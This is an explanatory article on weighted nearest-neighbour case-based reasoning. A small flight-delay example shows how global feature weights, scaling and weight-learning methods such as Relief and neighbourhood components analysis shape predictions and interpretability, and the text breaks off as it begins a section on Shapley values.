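# Weighted nearest-neighbour reasoning as an interpretable model, and how global feature weights limit its accuracy

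## Stored cases and weighted distance

Case-based reasoning is a family of artificial intelligence methods that solve a new problem by finding similar past problems and reusing their solutions. For prediction, a program stores past examples, measures the distance of each from the new situation, and predicts from the closest few. Researchers usually consider case-based reasoning an interpretable form of machine learning because a person can look at those few examples and redo the arithmetic. This simplicity may reduce accuracy, because such a program often has little to adjust beyond one weight for each property it compares.

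A *feature* is one recorded property of a situation, such as how late an aircraft arrived from its previous flight. The *outcome* is what someone wants to predict, such as how late the aircraft then took off. A *case* is a past example stored with its feature values and known outcome. A *query* is a new situation with feature values but no outcome yet.

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. A system that forecasts flight delays would retrieve a few earlier flights similar to tonight's and reuse their delays to make a forecast. After departure, the system would revise the forecast against the true delay and retain tonight's flight as a new case. Each solved problem is added to the store and can be used for the next one immediately.

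Much of the early work dealt with cases that held far more than a row of numbers. By Aamodt and Plaza's account, the first program that could be called a case-based reasoner was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's symptoms. In an example from the chapter *Case-Based Reasoning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a computer help desk may retrieve an old fix and alter it to suit the caller's software and printer. Aamodt and Plaza did not consider a bare list of feature values with a class attached to be a typical case. They called reasoning from such lists instance-based, and noted that it needs a relatively large number of examples to make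 up for its lack of background knowledge.

Weighted nearest-neighbour prediction is a simple form of case-based reasoning. The system reuses retrieved cases by taking a vote or an average, and revision means waiting for the true outcome. The quality of a prediction therefore depends mostly on which cases the system retrieves.

### Measuring distance

The usual retrieval method is *k-nearest neighbours* (k-NN), which goes back to work by Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges in 1951. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2007) divides it into two stages, finding the k stored cases closest to the query and then predicting from their outcomes. The designer chooses k, which is usually a small whole number. Training can consist only of storing the cases, which leaves nearly all the computation until a query arrives. A plain search then compares the query with every stored case on every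 feature, so the computation grows with the number of cases and the number of features. Indexing schemes shorten the search. Some return exactly the cases that a full search would, but others, such as the footprint-based retrieval that Cunningham and Delany describe, don't guarantee this. That is a reason to prefer exact schemes when outsiders should be able to check a prediction.

"Closest" needs a definition, and case-based systems often use the weighted Euclidean distance. For a query q and a case c with m features each, it is

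d(q, c) = √( w₁(q₁ − c₁)² + w₂(q₂ − c₂)² + … + wₘ(qₘ − cₘ)² )

Each w is a *global feature weight*, a non-negative number for one feature that stays the same for every query and every case. When all weights equal 1, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The textbook chapter *Instance-Based Learning* describes weighting as stretching some axes of the space and shortening others. Because each weight multiplies a squared difference, a weight of 4 doubles the length of an axis, and a weight of 0 removes the feature. Squared distances are enough for ranking cases, since taking the square root doesn't change their order.

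Other distance formulas can select different neighbours. The basic version in Cunningham and Delany is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the weighted absolute differences. They compare the point (1, 1) with (5, 1) and (4, 4). The Manhattan distances are 4 to (5, 1) and 6 to (4, 4), and the Euclidean distances are 4 and 4.24. With cubes and a cube root instead of squares and a square root, the distances are 4 and 3.78, so (4, 4) becomes the nearer point. Higher powers penalise one large difference more heavily than two moderate ones.

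Numeric features also need a common scale for the distance to be meaningful. Suppose the previous-leg delay (the delay on the aircraft's preceding flight) ran from 0 to 60 minutes in the store, while airport congestion ran from 0 to 1. A difference of 12 minutes would add 144 to the squared distance, but the largest possible difference in congestion would add only 1. The difference in scale would make congestion hardly matter, even though nobody chose that. The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's smallest stored value and divide by its range, so that every numeric feature runs from 0 to 1.

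Scaling a feature therefore changes its effective weight. Using raw minutes in this example has the same effect as multiplying the weight on previous-leg delay by 60 squared, or 3,600. Dividing by the range also makes the result sensitive to extreme values. A single stored flight with a previous-leg delay of 600 minutes would widen the range tenfold, shrink every ordinary scaled difference to a tenth of its size, and cut the feature's effective weight to a hundredth.

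Categorical values such as the airline or aircraft type cannot be subtracted. A common rule counts 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ, so a mismatch counts as much as the full range of a numeric feature. Another option is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) uses it to turn mixed tables into purely numeric ones. Two different airlines then differ in two columns, which adds 2 to the squared distance instead of the 1 added under the simpler rule. Such choices can reorder the neighbours, and a reader who sees only the list of weights can easily miss them.

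### A worked example

For example, a store might hold four past flights, with previous-leg delay and airport congestion both scaled from 0 to 1. The query flight has a previous-leg delay of 0.70 and congestion of 0.30, and k is 2.

| Case | Previous-leg delay | Airport congestion | Take-off delay | Squared distance, weights (1, 1) | Squared distance, weights (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 40 min | 0.05 | 0.1625 |
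| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 35 min | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 5 min | 0.3625 | 1.441 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 8 min | 0.50 | 1.0625 |

With equal weights, the two nearest cases are A and C, so the forecast is the average of 40 and 5, which is 22.5 minutes. Case B is slightly farther from the query than C. Its previous-leg delay differs from the query's by only 0.10, but its congestion differs by 0.60, and the squares add up to 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37, compared with 0.3625 for C.

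If previous-leg delay instead has a weight of 4 and congestion a weight of 0.25, the sum for B becomes 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, so B is now the nearest case and A the second nearest. C drops to last place because its large difference in previous-leg delay now counts four times. The forecast is the average of 35 and 40, or 37.5 minutes. The cases and the query have not changed, so the 15-minute difference between the two forecasts comes entirely from the weights.

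The stored outcomes give some reason to prefer the second set. A and B both followed a badly delayed flight and left 40 and 35 minutes late, although one met light congestion and the other heavy. C and D followed flights with little delay and left 5 and 8 minutes late, again under very different congestion. In this store, the outcome tracks previous-leg delay much more closely than congestion, though four flights are far too few to establish a pattern.

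How much the weights matter depends on k. When the forecast is a plain average of the k nearest cases, the weights affect only which cases are included. With k = 1, the forecast is 40 minutes under equal weights and 35 under the unequal ones. With k = 3, the forecasts are 26.7 and 27.7 minutes. With k = 4, the average includes every stored flight, so both forecasts are 22 minutes.

Many systems let closer cases count for more. If each retrieved case counts in proportion to the inverse of its distance, the equal-weights forecast with k = 2 rises from 22.5 to about 30.5 minutes, because A is much nearer to the query than C. *Instance-Based Learning* uses the inverse of the squared distance, which would raise the forecast to about 35.8. Both rules bring the forecast closer to 37.5 without changing the feature weights, so a comparison between two sets of weights should hold k and the averaging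 rule fixed.

When the outcome is a category, the model takes a vote among the retrieved cases and predicts the most common category. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic patient records that contain lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide. Of the five records nearest to their test patient, four belong to people without Covid-19 and one, the most distant, to a person with it, so the model predicts no Covid-19. Unlike an average, a vote can tie. If "late" means more than 15 minutes, A and C split one to one under equal weights, and the designer needs a different k or a distance-weighted vote to break the tie.

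### Neighbours and prototypes

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two broad types of case-based technique. Nearest-neighbour models compare a query with stored cases, while prototype models compare it with a few *prototypes*, representative examples learned during training. Prototypes save computation because the query does not have to be compared with every stored case. Rudin and colleagues add that a query's nearest neighbours may represent their class poorly, in which case a person learns little from looking at them.

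A prototype may not match any real case. Averaging A and B gives a "late" prototype at (0.85, 0.55) with a delay of 37.5 minutes, and averaging C and D gives a "nearly on time" prototype at (0.15, 0.525) with a delay of 6.5 minutes. The query is much closer to the late prototype, even with equal weights, so this model forecasts 37.5 minutes. But no flight in the store had the values (0.85, 0.55), so an analyst could not look up its weather or crew. Some methods avoid this problem by choosing prototypes from the real cases, while others, including certain neural networks, compute them. k-NN retrieves only real records, including any that are unusual or contain recording errors.

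### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one constrained, in ways specific to its field of use, to be easier for people to understand. In weighted k-NN, a person can inspect the actual weights and cases that produced the prediction. A *black-box model*, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees, performs a computation too large or complicated for a person to follow. Rudin and colleagues also apply the term to formulas that their owners keep secret.

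People who use a black-box model often rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction. It might list the features that seem to have mattered, or it might be a simpler model that imitates the black box. Such an explanation can look reasonable and still be wrong about the model. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that courts in the United States use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica worked with an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues reject that inference, but say that COMPAS's dependence on race remains unclear because the formula is secret. The weights 4 and 0.25 for the four flights above cannot be wrong about the model in this way, because they are the weights it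 uses.

Showing people similar cases does not by itself make a system interpretable in this sense. If a neural network makes a prediction without using any stored cases, a designer can still retrieve similar ones to illustrate it, but they are then a post-hoc explanation. Interpretability also depends on the number of cases. Guidotti and colleagues measure the complexity of a case-based model by the number of cases retrieved for a single prediction and the number stored for the model as a whole. With k = 3 and a million stored flights, a person can follow any one forecast and still have no overview of how the system behaves across all of them.

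In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, a paper on flight delays, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) open with two claims about models of this kind. One is that global weights make them interpretable. A testable version of this claim is that global weights and retrieved cases together make a decision *traceable*, meaning that anyone who has them can recompute the prediction exactly, as with the 37.5 minutes above. Being able to recompute a forecast does not establish that a person understands it or can tell when to doubt it.

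The other claim is that concentrating the learning in global weights can limit accuracy. This is narrower than the familiar idea that interpretable models must be less accurate, for which Rudin and colleagues find no general scientific evidence. It also applies only to stores of realistic size, because k-NN provably approaches the lowest possible error as the number of cases grows without limit and k grows at a suitable rate. In the example, weights of 4 and 0.25 may suit aircraft that arrive late. But when an aircraft arrives on time, congestion may be the main thing that can still delay it, and the model keeps the weight of congestion at 0.25.

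## What a global feature weight means and how it is learned

A global feature weight scales its feature's axis by the square root of the weight, so the flight weights of 4 and 0.25 double the axis for previous-leg delay and halve the axis for airport congestion. Mollah (2025), in *On pattern classification with weighted dimensions*, plots the points at a fixed distance from a centre and finds a shape elongated along the low-weight axes. For the flights, this shape is an ellipse four times as long along the congestion axis as along the previous-leg delay axis. A stored flight can therefore differ much more in congestion than in previous-leg delay and still count as near.

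The weights also determine how differences in one feature compare with differences in another. Two differences δ₁ and δ₂ add equally to the distance when w₁δ₁² = w₂δ₂², so one unit of difference in the first feature counts as much as √(w₁/w₂) units in the second. With weights of 4 for previous-leg delay and 0.25 for congestion, this ratio is √16 = 4. A difference of 0.10 in previous-leg delay, or 6 minutes if the feature runs from 0 to 60 minutes, therefore counts as much as a difference of 0.40 in congestion.

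This rate applies to whole differences counted from zero, not to small changes in existing differences. Flight A differs from the query by 0.20 in previous-leg delay and 0.10 in congestion. If the congestion difference fell to zero, the delay difference could grow by only 0.0016 without changing the total distance, because the distance formula squares the differences. The rate of 4 would wrongly give 0.025.

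The rate also depends on the distance formula. Mollah observes that weights have less effect when the formula uses higher powers. A weight of 16 stretches an axis sixteenfold with absolute differences, fourfold with squared differences, and by about a third with tenth powers. A list of weights is therefore hard to interpret without its distance formula.

### What a weight does not measure

The direction of a feature's effect comes entirely from the stored outcomes, not from its weight. In a linear regression, a coefficient of 0.5 on previous-leg delay would mean that each extra minute adds half a minute to the forecast. A distance weight can't show direction, because the squared difference is the same whether the stored flight's previous leg was later or earlier than the query's. Suppose the stored outcomes were swapped, so that A and B left 5 and 8 minutes late and C and D left 40 and 35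 minutes late. Flights that followed a long delay would now have the shorter delays, but weights of 4 and 0.25 would work as well as before.

The size of a weight depends on how the designer scaled the feature, as the comparison between raw minutes and scaled values showed. Even when every feature runs from 0 to 1, equal weights don't give equal influence, because some features vary more than others. If a yes-or-no feature splits the stored cases evenly, half of all randomly chosen pairs differ by 1 and the rest by 0, so the average squared difference is 0.5. For a numeric feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is one sixth. With equal weights, the yes-or-no feature therefore contributes three times as much to the average squared distance.

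*Feature weighting for data analysis via evolutionary simulation* (2025) deals with a similar problem in a system that scores office listings. It measures a feature's impact as its weight multiplied by the spread of its values. The feature for whether an office has a balcony had the largest impact, 0.338 compared with 0.207 for the next feature, partly because yes-or-no features take only the two extreme values and so have a wide spread.

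Correlated features can split their weight arbitrarily. If a store recorded previous-leg delay once in minutes and once in seconds, the two columns would be identical after scaling, and only the sum of their weights would affect any distance. Weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3 would retrieve the same cases. A person who saw the 0 might wrongly conclude that the delay didn't matter. If a method instead scored each column separately and gave both the full 4, the delay would count too much, with a total weight of 8.

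Real stores often contain several features that describe the same thing, though seldom exact copies. *FlightSense* (2026) describes a flight-delay system that uses an ensemble of decision trees, and ranks features by gain, a measure of how much the splits on a feature improve the trees. The top four all describe the aircraft's earlier movements that day: the previous arrival delay (175.2), a tight turnaround (113.2), the turnaround itself (93.3) and whether this is the aircraft's first flight (91.4). Flight distance is next, at 44.5. No single number in the list measures how much these movements matter together.

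A feature's weight is also not its share of a particular distance. With weights of 4 and 0.25, the squared distances in the flight example break down as follows.

| Case | From previous-leg delay | From congestion | Congestion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 1.5% |
| B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 69% |
| C | 1.44 | 0.0006 | under 0.1% |
| D | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 6% |

Congestion has the small weight, yet it supplies 0.09 of the 0.13 that separates B from the query. This is common among retrieved cases because they tend to match the query on the heavily weighted features, which leaves much of the remaining difference in the other features. If a store were so dense that cases lay evenly in all directions around the query, the neighbours would fill a ball in the stretched space. Every feature with a weight above zero would then supply the same average share of their squared distances, whatever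 the weights were.

### Different weights with the same predictions

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so weights of 4 and 0.25 retrieve the same cases as 16 and 1. Designers often settle the scale by fixing the total, and Mollah makes the weights add up to the number of features. If they add up to 1 instead, the flight weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. A reader could easily mistake the 0.94 for previous-leg delay's share of the forecast.

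The ratio between weights matters, but only at certain thresholds. B is nearer to the query than C when

0.01w₁ + 0.36w₂ < 0.36w₁ + 0.0025w₂

which simplifies to w₁/w₂ > 0.3575/0.35, or about 1.02. Above this ratio, the two nearest flights are A and B and the forecast is 37.5 minutes. Below it, they are A and C and the forecast is 22.5 minutes. With k = 2 and a plain average, no choice of weights gives any other forecast for this query, except exactly at the threshold. Ratios of 1.1, 16 and one million all give 37.5. If closer cases count for more, the forecast does move with the ratio, though not by much: weighting by inverse distance gives about 38.6 minutes at a ratio of 1.1 and 37.4 at 16.

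More queries add more thresholds, but they may still leave a wide range of equally good weights. *Leave-one-out testing* removes each stored case in turn, predicts its outcome from the remaining cases and compares the prediction with the known outcome. For the four flights with k = 1, equal weights give an average error of 9.5 minutes. Every ratio above about 1.37 gives an average error of 4 minutes, including the extreme where congestion has no weight, so we cannot tell from these data whether congestion matters a little or not at all.

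*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines a *Rashomon set* as all models in a given class whose error on the data is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. In the flight example, models whose weights have very different ratios belong to this set even when the tolerance is zero.

Such a set can be more stable than any single model picked from it. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that when K of n data points change, a model from the old set also belongs to the new one if the tolerance grows by an amount proportional to K/n. In tests on four datasets, the old and new sets overlapped heavily. The result doesn't carry over exactly to k-NN, because the stored cases are part of the model and changing one can alter the predictions for its neighbours. Still, it suggests that reporting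 a range of good weights is safer than reporting only the best ones.

This limits how far a list of weights can explain a whole model. The list is enough to recompute any forecast when combined with the store, the scaling, k and the averaging rule. But weights of 4 and 0.25 don't show that previous-leg delay is sixteen times as important as congestion for late departures, since a ratio of 1.4 fits the same four flights equally well. A more careful account would give the range of ratios that produce similar error, state how each feature was scaled and treat closely related features as a group.

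### Scores computed in advance

The simplest way to learn weights is to compute a relevance score for each feature before using the distance to predict anything. A common choice is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature X and an outcome class Y it is

MI(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a feature value and a class. Suppose "late" again means more than 15 minutes, and each feature is "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it. High previous-leg delay then always goes with a late departure, and low delay never does, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Among the two flights with high congestion, one is late and one is not, and the same is true of the two with low congestion, so congestion scores 0. Used as weights, these scores retrieve A and B.

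The score depends heavily on the cut-off. If "high" previous-leg delay meant anything above 0.85, only A would qualify, and the feature's score would fall from 1 to about 0.31. Mutual information also favours features with many different values. *Toward better feature weighting algorithms* (Prat Masramon and Belanche Muñoz, 2005) gives the extreme example of an identification number, which determines the class of every stored case but is useless for a new one. In the flight store, the case letter would score 1 bit, as much as previous-leg delay. One remedy, the *gain ratio*, divides the score by the number of bits needed to specify the feature's value. The case letter takes 2 bits and the high-or-low delay takes 1, so their gain ratios are 0.5 and 1.

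Mollah uses a score that needs no cut-off. For each pair of classes, it divides the difference between the feature's means in the two classes by the sum of its standard deviations in those classes. Previous-leg delay averages 0.85 for the late flights and 0.15 for the others, with little variation within either group, so its score is 7. The score for congestion is 0.04. Mollah's formula can also mix the resulting weights with equal weights, using a constant that the designer sets between 0 and 1.

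Mollah compared these weights, without any mixing, with ordinary k-NN on five datasets. Average accuracy over nine settings rose from 81.4% to 94.1% on leukaemia gene data and from 74.9% to 83.4% on colon cancer gene data. On the other three datasets, the average gain was between 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points. The weighted method was less accurate than ordinary k-NN in three of the nine settings for diabetes and in one for breast cancer, so Mollah's statement that it never did worse is true only of the averages.

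Preset scores are convenient when nobody yet knows which features matter. *A Data-Driven Approach for Determining Weights in Global Similarity Functions* (2019) combines several of them to get initial weights for a new case-based system. Another kind of score comes from tree ensembles. Ahmed and colleagues weighted the features in their flight-delay model by importance scores from XGBoost, a widely used program for training such ensembles.

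The designer still has to choose how to convert any of these scores into weights. In the *FlightSense* list, the gain for previous arrival delay is about 5 times the gain for precipitation at the origin airport (33.8). The designer could use the gains directly as weights or square them first, which would raise the ratio to about 27. Squaring would keep the features in the same order but might change which cases are retrieved.

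*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) tests a version of k-NN in which each feature's weight multiplies the difference in how probable two values are within each class, rather than the difference between the values themselves. The weights come from a simple probabilistic classifier. Two very different values can then count as close because they are equally probable within each class, so the weight is no longer an exchange rate between the features' original units.

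### Relief

Relief, which Kenji Kira and Larry Rendell introduced in 1992, scores features by comparing each case with its close neighbours. It picks a case and finds its *nearest hit*, the closest case of the same class, and its *nearest miss*, the closest case of a different class. For each feature, it then makes the update

new score = old score − (difference from hit)/m + (difference from miss)/m

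where m is the number of cases it will pick in total. A useful feature should have similar values in nearby cases of the same class and different values in nearby cases of another class.

For example, let m be 4, so that Relief picks each flight once, starting with A. The nearest hit is B, the only other late flight, and the nearest miss is C. Previous-leg delay differs by 0.10 between A and B and by 0.80 between A and C, so its score rises by (0.80 − 0.10)/4 = 0.175. Congestion differs by 0.70 between A and B and by 0.05 between A and C, so its score falls by (0.70 − 0.05)/4 = 0.1625. After all four flights, the scores are 0.60 for previous-leg delay and −0.55 for congestion. A distance weight cannot be negative, so a designer who used these scores as weights would set congestion's weight to 0. The model would then ignore congestion and retrieve A and B.

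Marchiori's *Class Dependent Feature Weighting and K-Nearest Neighbor Classification* describes Relief as a greedy way to increase a margin defined on the nearest-neighbour classifier. This margin grows when a case's nearest miss is farther away than its nearest hit, which is what correct prediction with k = 1 requires. Relief therefore matches how k-NN works more closely than mutual information does, although it doesn't measure prediction errors.

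Later versions compare each case with several neighbours. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for choosing features, includes ReliefF with five nearest hits and misses, and weights the misses by how common their class is. For numeric outcomes such as minutes of delay, it uses a variant called RReliefF. This variant estimates how likely a feature is to differ between neighbours whose outcomes differ, instead of using hits and misses.

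Relief can detect features that matter only in combination. Suppose a flight is late when exactly one of two yes-or-no conditions holds. Knowing either condition alone leaves the chance of lateness at one half, so each has zero mutual information with the outcome. But with enough stored flights, a flight's nearest hit will match it on both conditions, while its nearest miss will differ on exactly one. Relief therefore raises the scores of both conditions. Ordinary k-NN with high weights on these two conditions can predict the outcome well.

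Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection*, using simulated genetic data where the relevant features were known. They ranked features from 1 (best) to 100 and averaged the ranks of the relevant ones. On data with interactions between pairs of features, mutual information gave an average rank of 49.6, hardly better than the 51.2 from random ordering. ReliefF with ten neighbours reached 16.1, and the best of the newer variants reached 9.9. With 1,600 cases and 100 features, no version reliably found features that mattered only in combinations of four or five.

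The methods that worked best for pairs of features compare each case with distant cases as well as near ones, which made them worse at finding features that matter on their own. With 10,000 features or more, they did no better at this than random ordering. The study measured only rankings, so it doesn't show how accurate k-NN would be with the scores as weights.

Relief has two weaknesses that matter for k-NN. Prat Masramon and Belanche Muñoz report that its scores get worse when the data contain redundant features. It also finds neighbours using the distance before any weights are learned, so poor initial scaling can mislead it. Hocke and Martinetz (2014), in *Maximum Distance Minimization for Feature Weighting*, measured this with k = 3. On a wine dataset with raw features, plain k-NN had an error rate of 30.3%, and Relief's weights raised it to 32.8%. Rescaling every feature to the same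 variance reduced the error rate to 3.9% for plain k-NN and 3.4% with Relief's weights.

Hocke and Martinetz proposed a method that chooses weights without depending on neighbours. It makes the largest distance within any class as small as possible while keeping cases of different classes at least 1 apart. Its error on the wines was 2.6% with or without rescaling. But a method that uses all pairs can miss local structure. On a set of Parkinson's disease data, after rescaling, Relief's error was 5.7% and the new method's was 10.3%.

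In contrast to Mollah's large gains, Hocke and Martinetz found that no weighting method clearly beat plain distance on four gene datasets, given how much the results varied between splits. These datasets had between 661 and 1,213 features and at most 248 cases. On their leukaemia data, which differ from Mollah's, plain k-NN already had an error rate of only 2.2%, so there was little room for improvement. Learning hundreds of weights from so few cases may help on some datasets but not others.

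### Learning from prediction errors

Another approach is to try different weights, measure how well k-NN predicts with them and keep the better ones. The tutorial site e2eml.school describes a simple version that scales all features to the same variance, sets every weight to 1, then repeatedly changes one randomly chosen weight and keeps the change if it improves performance.

For the four flights with k = 1, doubling the weight on previous-leg delay would cut the leave-one-out error from 9.5 to 4 minutes. No other weights give a smaller error, so the search would accept no further changes and end with a ratio of 2. A search that tripled the weight first would end with a ratio of 3, so the final weights depend partly on the order of the trials.

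Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces error fastest, is usually more efficient when there are many features. But it doesn't work directly on the error of k-NN, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the neighbours the same. The error stays flat, then jumps when one case replaces another as a neighbour.

*Neighbourhood components analysis*, which Jacob Goldberger, Sam Roweis, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton developed in 2004, avoids this problem with soft neighbours. Each case i picks one other case j at random, with a probability that falls smoothly with distance:

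p(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)²) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)²)

The sum runs over every case k except i itself. The method then maximises the expected number of cases that pick a neighbour of their own class:

F(w) = Σ pᵢ, where pᵢ = Σ p(i, j) over all j in the same class as i

In its general form, the method learns a matrix that can mix features together. Restricted to one weight per feature, it uses the weighted Euclidean distance for d, and the slope for a feature f has a simple form:

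∂F/∂w_f = Σ pᵢ (Mᵢ − Sᵢ)

Mᵢ is the average squared difference on feature f between case i and all its soft neighbours, and Sᵢ is the same average over soft neighbours of its own class only. The weight rises when cases of the same class are more alike on the feature than soft neighbours in general. This update resembles Relief, but the neighbours change as the weights change. To keep the weights nonnegative, a designer can write each one as the square of another number and learn that number instead.

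With equal weights, the model picks B, the other late flight, as flight A's neighbour with a probability of 0.39. Flight A contributes +0.134 to the slope for previous-leg delay and −0.078 to the slope for congestion, so a small step raises the first weight and lowers the second. With weights of 4 for previous-leg delay and 0.25 for congestion, the probability is 0.80.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the probabilities. With weights of 40 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 0.25, the probability that A picks B is above 0.999, although ordinary k-NN would retrieve the same cases with either pair. When larger weights can separate the classes perfectly, F keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite set of weights is best. Designers can stop training early or add a penalty for large weights. In either case, the absolute size of the learned weights reflects how sharply the method distinguishes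 near from far, but it has no meaning once the weights are used in ordinary k-NN.

For numeric outcomes, the designer can replace the vote with an average of the other cases' outcomes, weighted by p(i, j), and minimise the squared error. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) uses a related method, metric learning for kernel regression, to learn one of the distances for its k-NN models.

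### The 1997 comparison

By the mid-1990s, researchers had proposed many weighting methods but had rarely tested them against each other. Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri (1997), in *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods*, classified the methods and compared a selection of them. Prinn, in slides on the same paper, lists the five dimensions of their framework:

| Dimension | Options |
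|---|---|
| Bias | feedback from performance, or preset scores |
| Weight space | continuous weights, or only 0 and 1 |
| Representation | features as given, or transformed |
| Generality | global weights, or local ones |
| Knowledge | little domain knowledge, or a lot |

The experiments mainly covered the first dimension, using 14 datasets, ten of which offered controlled conditions. Plain k-NN was the control. The performance methods were ReliefF and k-NN VSM, which uses gradients to reduce leave-one-out error, as neighbourhood components analysis later did. The preset methods were mutual information, a score based on conditional probabilities, and two versions of the value difference metric, which compares feature values by their class distributions. As Prat Masramon and Belanche Muñoz describe it, this metric gives a weight to each value of a feature, so it falls outside the definition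 of a global feature weight used here.

The clearest reason to prefer performance feedback came from the parity task, where the performance methods were more accurate than the preset ones. In a parity problem, the class depends on whether an odd or even number of yes-or-no features are "yes", as with the two conditions for a late flight above. Wettschereck and colleagues concluded that performance feedback handles interacting features better, needs less pre-processing and generally needs less training data.

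Some of the poor results for preset methods came from how the experimenters had prepared the data. On a task where the class followed a sine wave, these methods did badly because of unsuitable cut-offs for turning numbers into categories. With better cut-offs, they scored about three standard deviations above plain k-NN, according to Prinn.

The boundary between the two groups is also debatable. Wettschereck and colleagues counted ReliefF as a performance method, but Kazemi-Nia and colleagues classify the Relief family as filters, which score features independently of any particular predictor. The 2026 results on pairs of features support the older finding about mutual information. They also show that a method can detect interactions without measuring prediction errors, as long as it uses neighbours.

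In the comparison, continuous weights also tended to beat feature selection, which only keeps or drops features, on tasks where some features were useful but less important than others. Prinn's slides omit this condition and present weighting as better overall, which is a broader claim than Wettschereck and colleagues made.

### Weights set or edited by experts

People can also set the weights by hand. Ahmed and colleagues see this as an advantage of having only one weight per feature. An air traffic specialist who knows that delay on the previous leg is important can raise its weight without retraining anything.

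The specialist still has to translate a judgement into a number. Doubling the distance that a given difference in previous-leg delay contributes means multiplying its weight by four, because the distance formula takes a square root. The effect on forecasts is also hard to guess from the list of weights. With k = 2 and a plain average, raising the previous-leg delay weight from 4 to 8 would not change the query flight's forecast. Raising the congestion weight from 0.25 to 5 would lower the ratio of the two weights to 0.8, replace neighbour B with C and cut the forecast from 37.5 to 22.5 minutes. Each edit applies to every query, including kinds of flight that the specialist wasn't thinking about, so it makes sense to repeat the leave-one-out test after an edit and look at the forecasts that changed.

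Experts may find it easier to judge cases than weights. Stahl and Gabel (2006) propose learning from relative feedback, which compares how useful cases are for a given query. A dispatcher might say that B is a better guide to tonight's flight than C. With the plain Euclidean formula, that judgement requires a ratio above 1.02, and further judgements would narrow the range.

Stahl and Gabel argue that statistical scores and leave-one-out tests work only for classification, because these methods require an absolute measure of whether a retrieved case was useful. This seems too strict for flight delays, where the error in minutes is such a measure. Their argument is more persuasive when the stored solution is a plan or a design, because there may be no single correct solution to test against.

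## Tracing a prediction to weights and cases

A k-NN forecast is an average, so it splits exactly into one share per retrieved case. With weights of 4 for previous-leg delay and 0.25 for congestion, the forecast of 37.5 minutes is the sum of 17.5 minutes from flight B (half of its 35) and 20 minutes from flight A (half of its 40). Each squared distance also splits into one term per feature, so anyone with the query, the weights, the scaling and the two records can redo these sums.

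The same terms explain why one case ranks above another. B's squared distance is 0.9325 smaller than D's. Previous-leg delay puts B ahead by 0.96 and congestion reduces that lead by 0.0275, so B's lead comes entirely from previous-leg delay.

To check that A and B were the nearest flights, a person needs the distances to C and D as well as the two records. In a large store, they need the distance to every case, so an outside auditor must either have access to the whole store or trust the search. The auditor also needs the rule for breaking ties, because two cases at the same distance may have different outcomes.

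The trace ends at the stored values, so it doesn't explain why B left 35 minutes late, or why someone chose weights of 4 and 0.25 when many other pairs give the same forecast.

### Removing a case

A person can also work out what the forecast would have been without a particular case. If the model uses a plain average, removing a retrieved case i changes the forecast by

(yₖ₊₁ − yᵢ) / k

where yᵢ is the outcome of the removed case and yₖ₊₁ is the outcome of the next nearest one, which takes its place. Removing B brings in D, so the forecast changes by (8 − 35)/2 = −13.5 minutes, from 37.5 to 24. Removing A instead gives 21.5. Removing C or D changes nothing, because neither was among the two nearest.

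This calculation keeps the weights fixed, but if a program learned them from a store that included B, it might learn different ones without B. For this query, D replaces B only if the weight on previous-leg delay is more than 2.25 times the weight on congestion. Below that ratio, C replaces B, and the forecast is 22.5 minutes.

The gap between the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th nearest cases is a quick check on how fragile a forecast is. If the query moves by a weighted distance r, its distance to any stored case changes by at most r, so the retrieved cases stay the same as long as the query moves by less than half the gap. With weights of 4 and 0.25, the second and third nearest flights are 0.403 and 1.031 away, a gap of 0.628. The previous-leg delay could therefore change by at least 9 minutes in either direction without changing the neighbours.

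With equal weights, the second and third distances are 0.602 and 0.608. The gap is so small that raising congestion from 0.30 to 0.31 replaces C with B and increases the forecast from 22.5 to 37.5 minutes. Someone who saw only the two retrieved flights couldn't tell that the forecast is this sensitive. Showing the next case and the forecast it would produce would help, since a small gap is harmless when the next case has a similar outcome. A wide gap doesn't prove that the forecast is good, because the query can still be far from every stored case.

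### Credit for each case

Removing one case at a time can miss cases that matter only when others are absent. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, takes this into account. It averages what a case adds over every possible smaller store that it could join:

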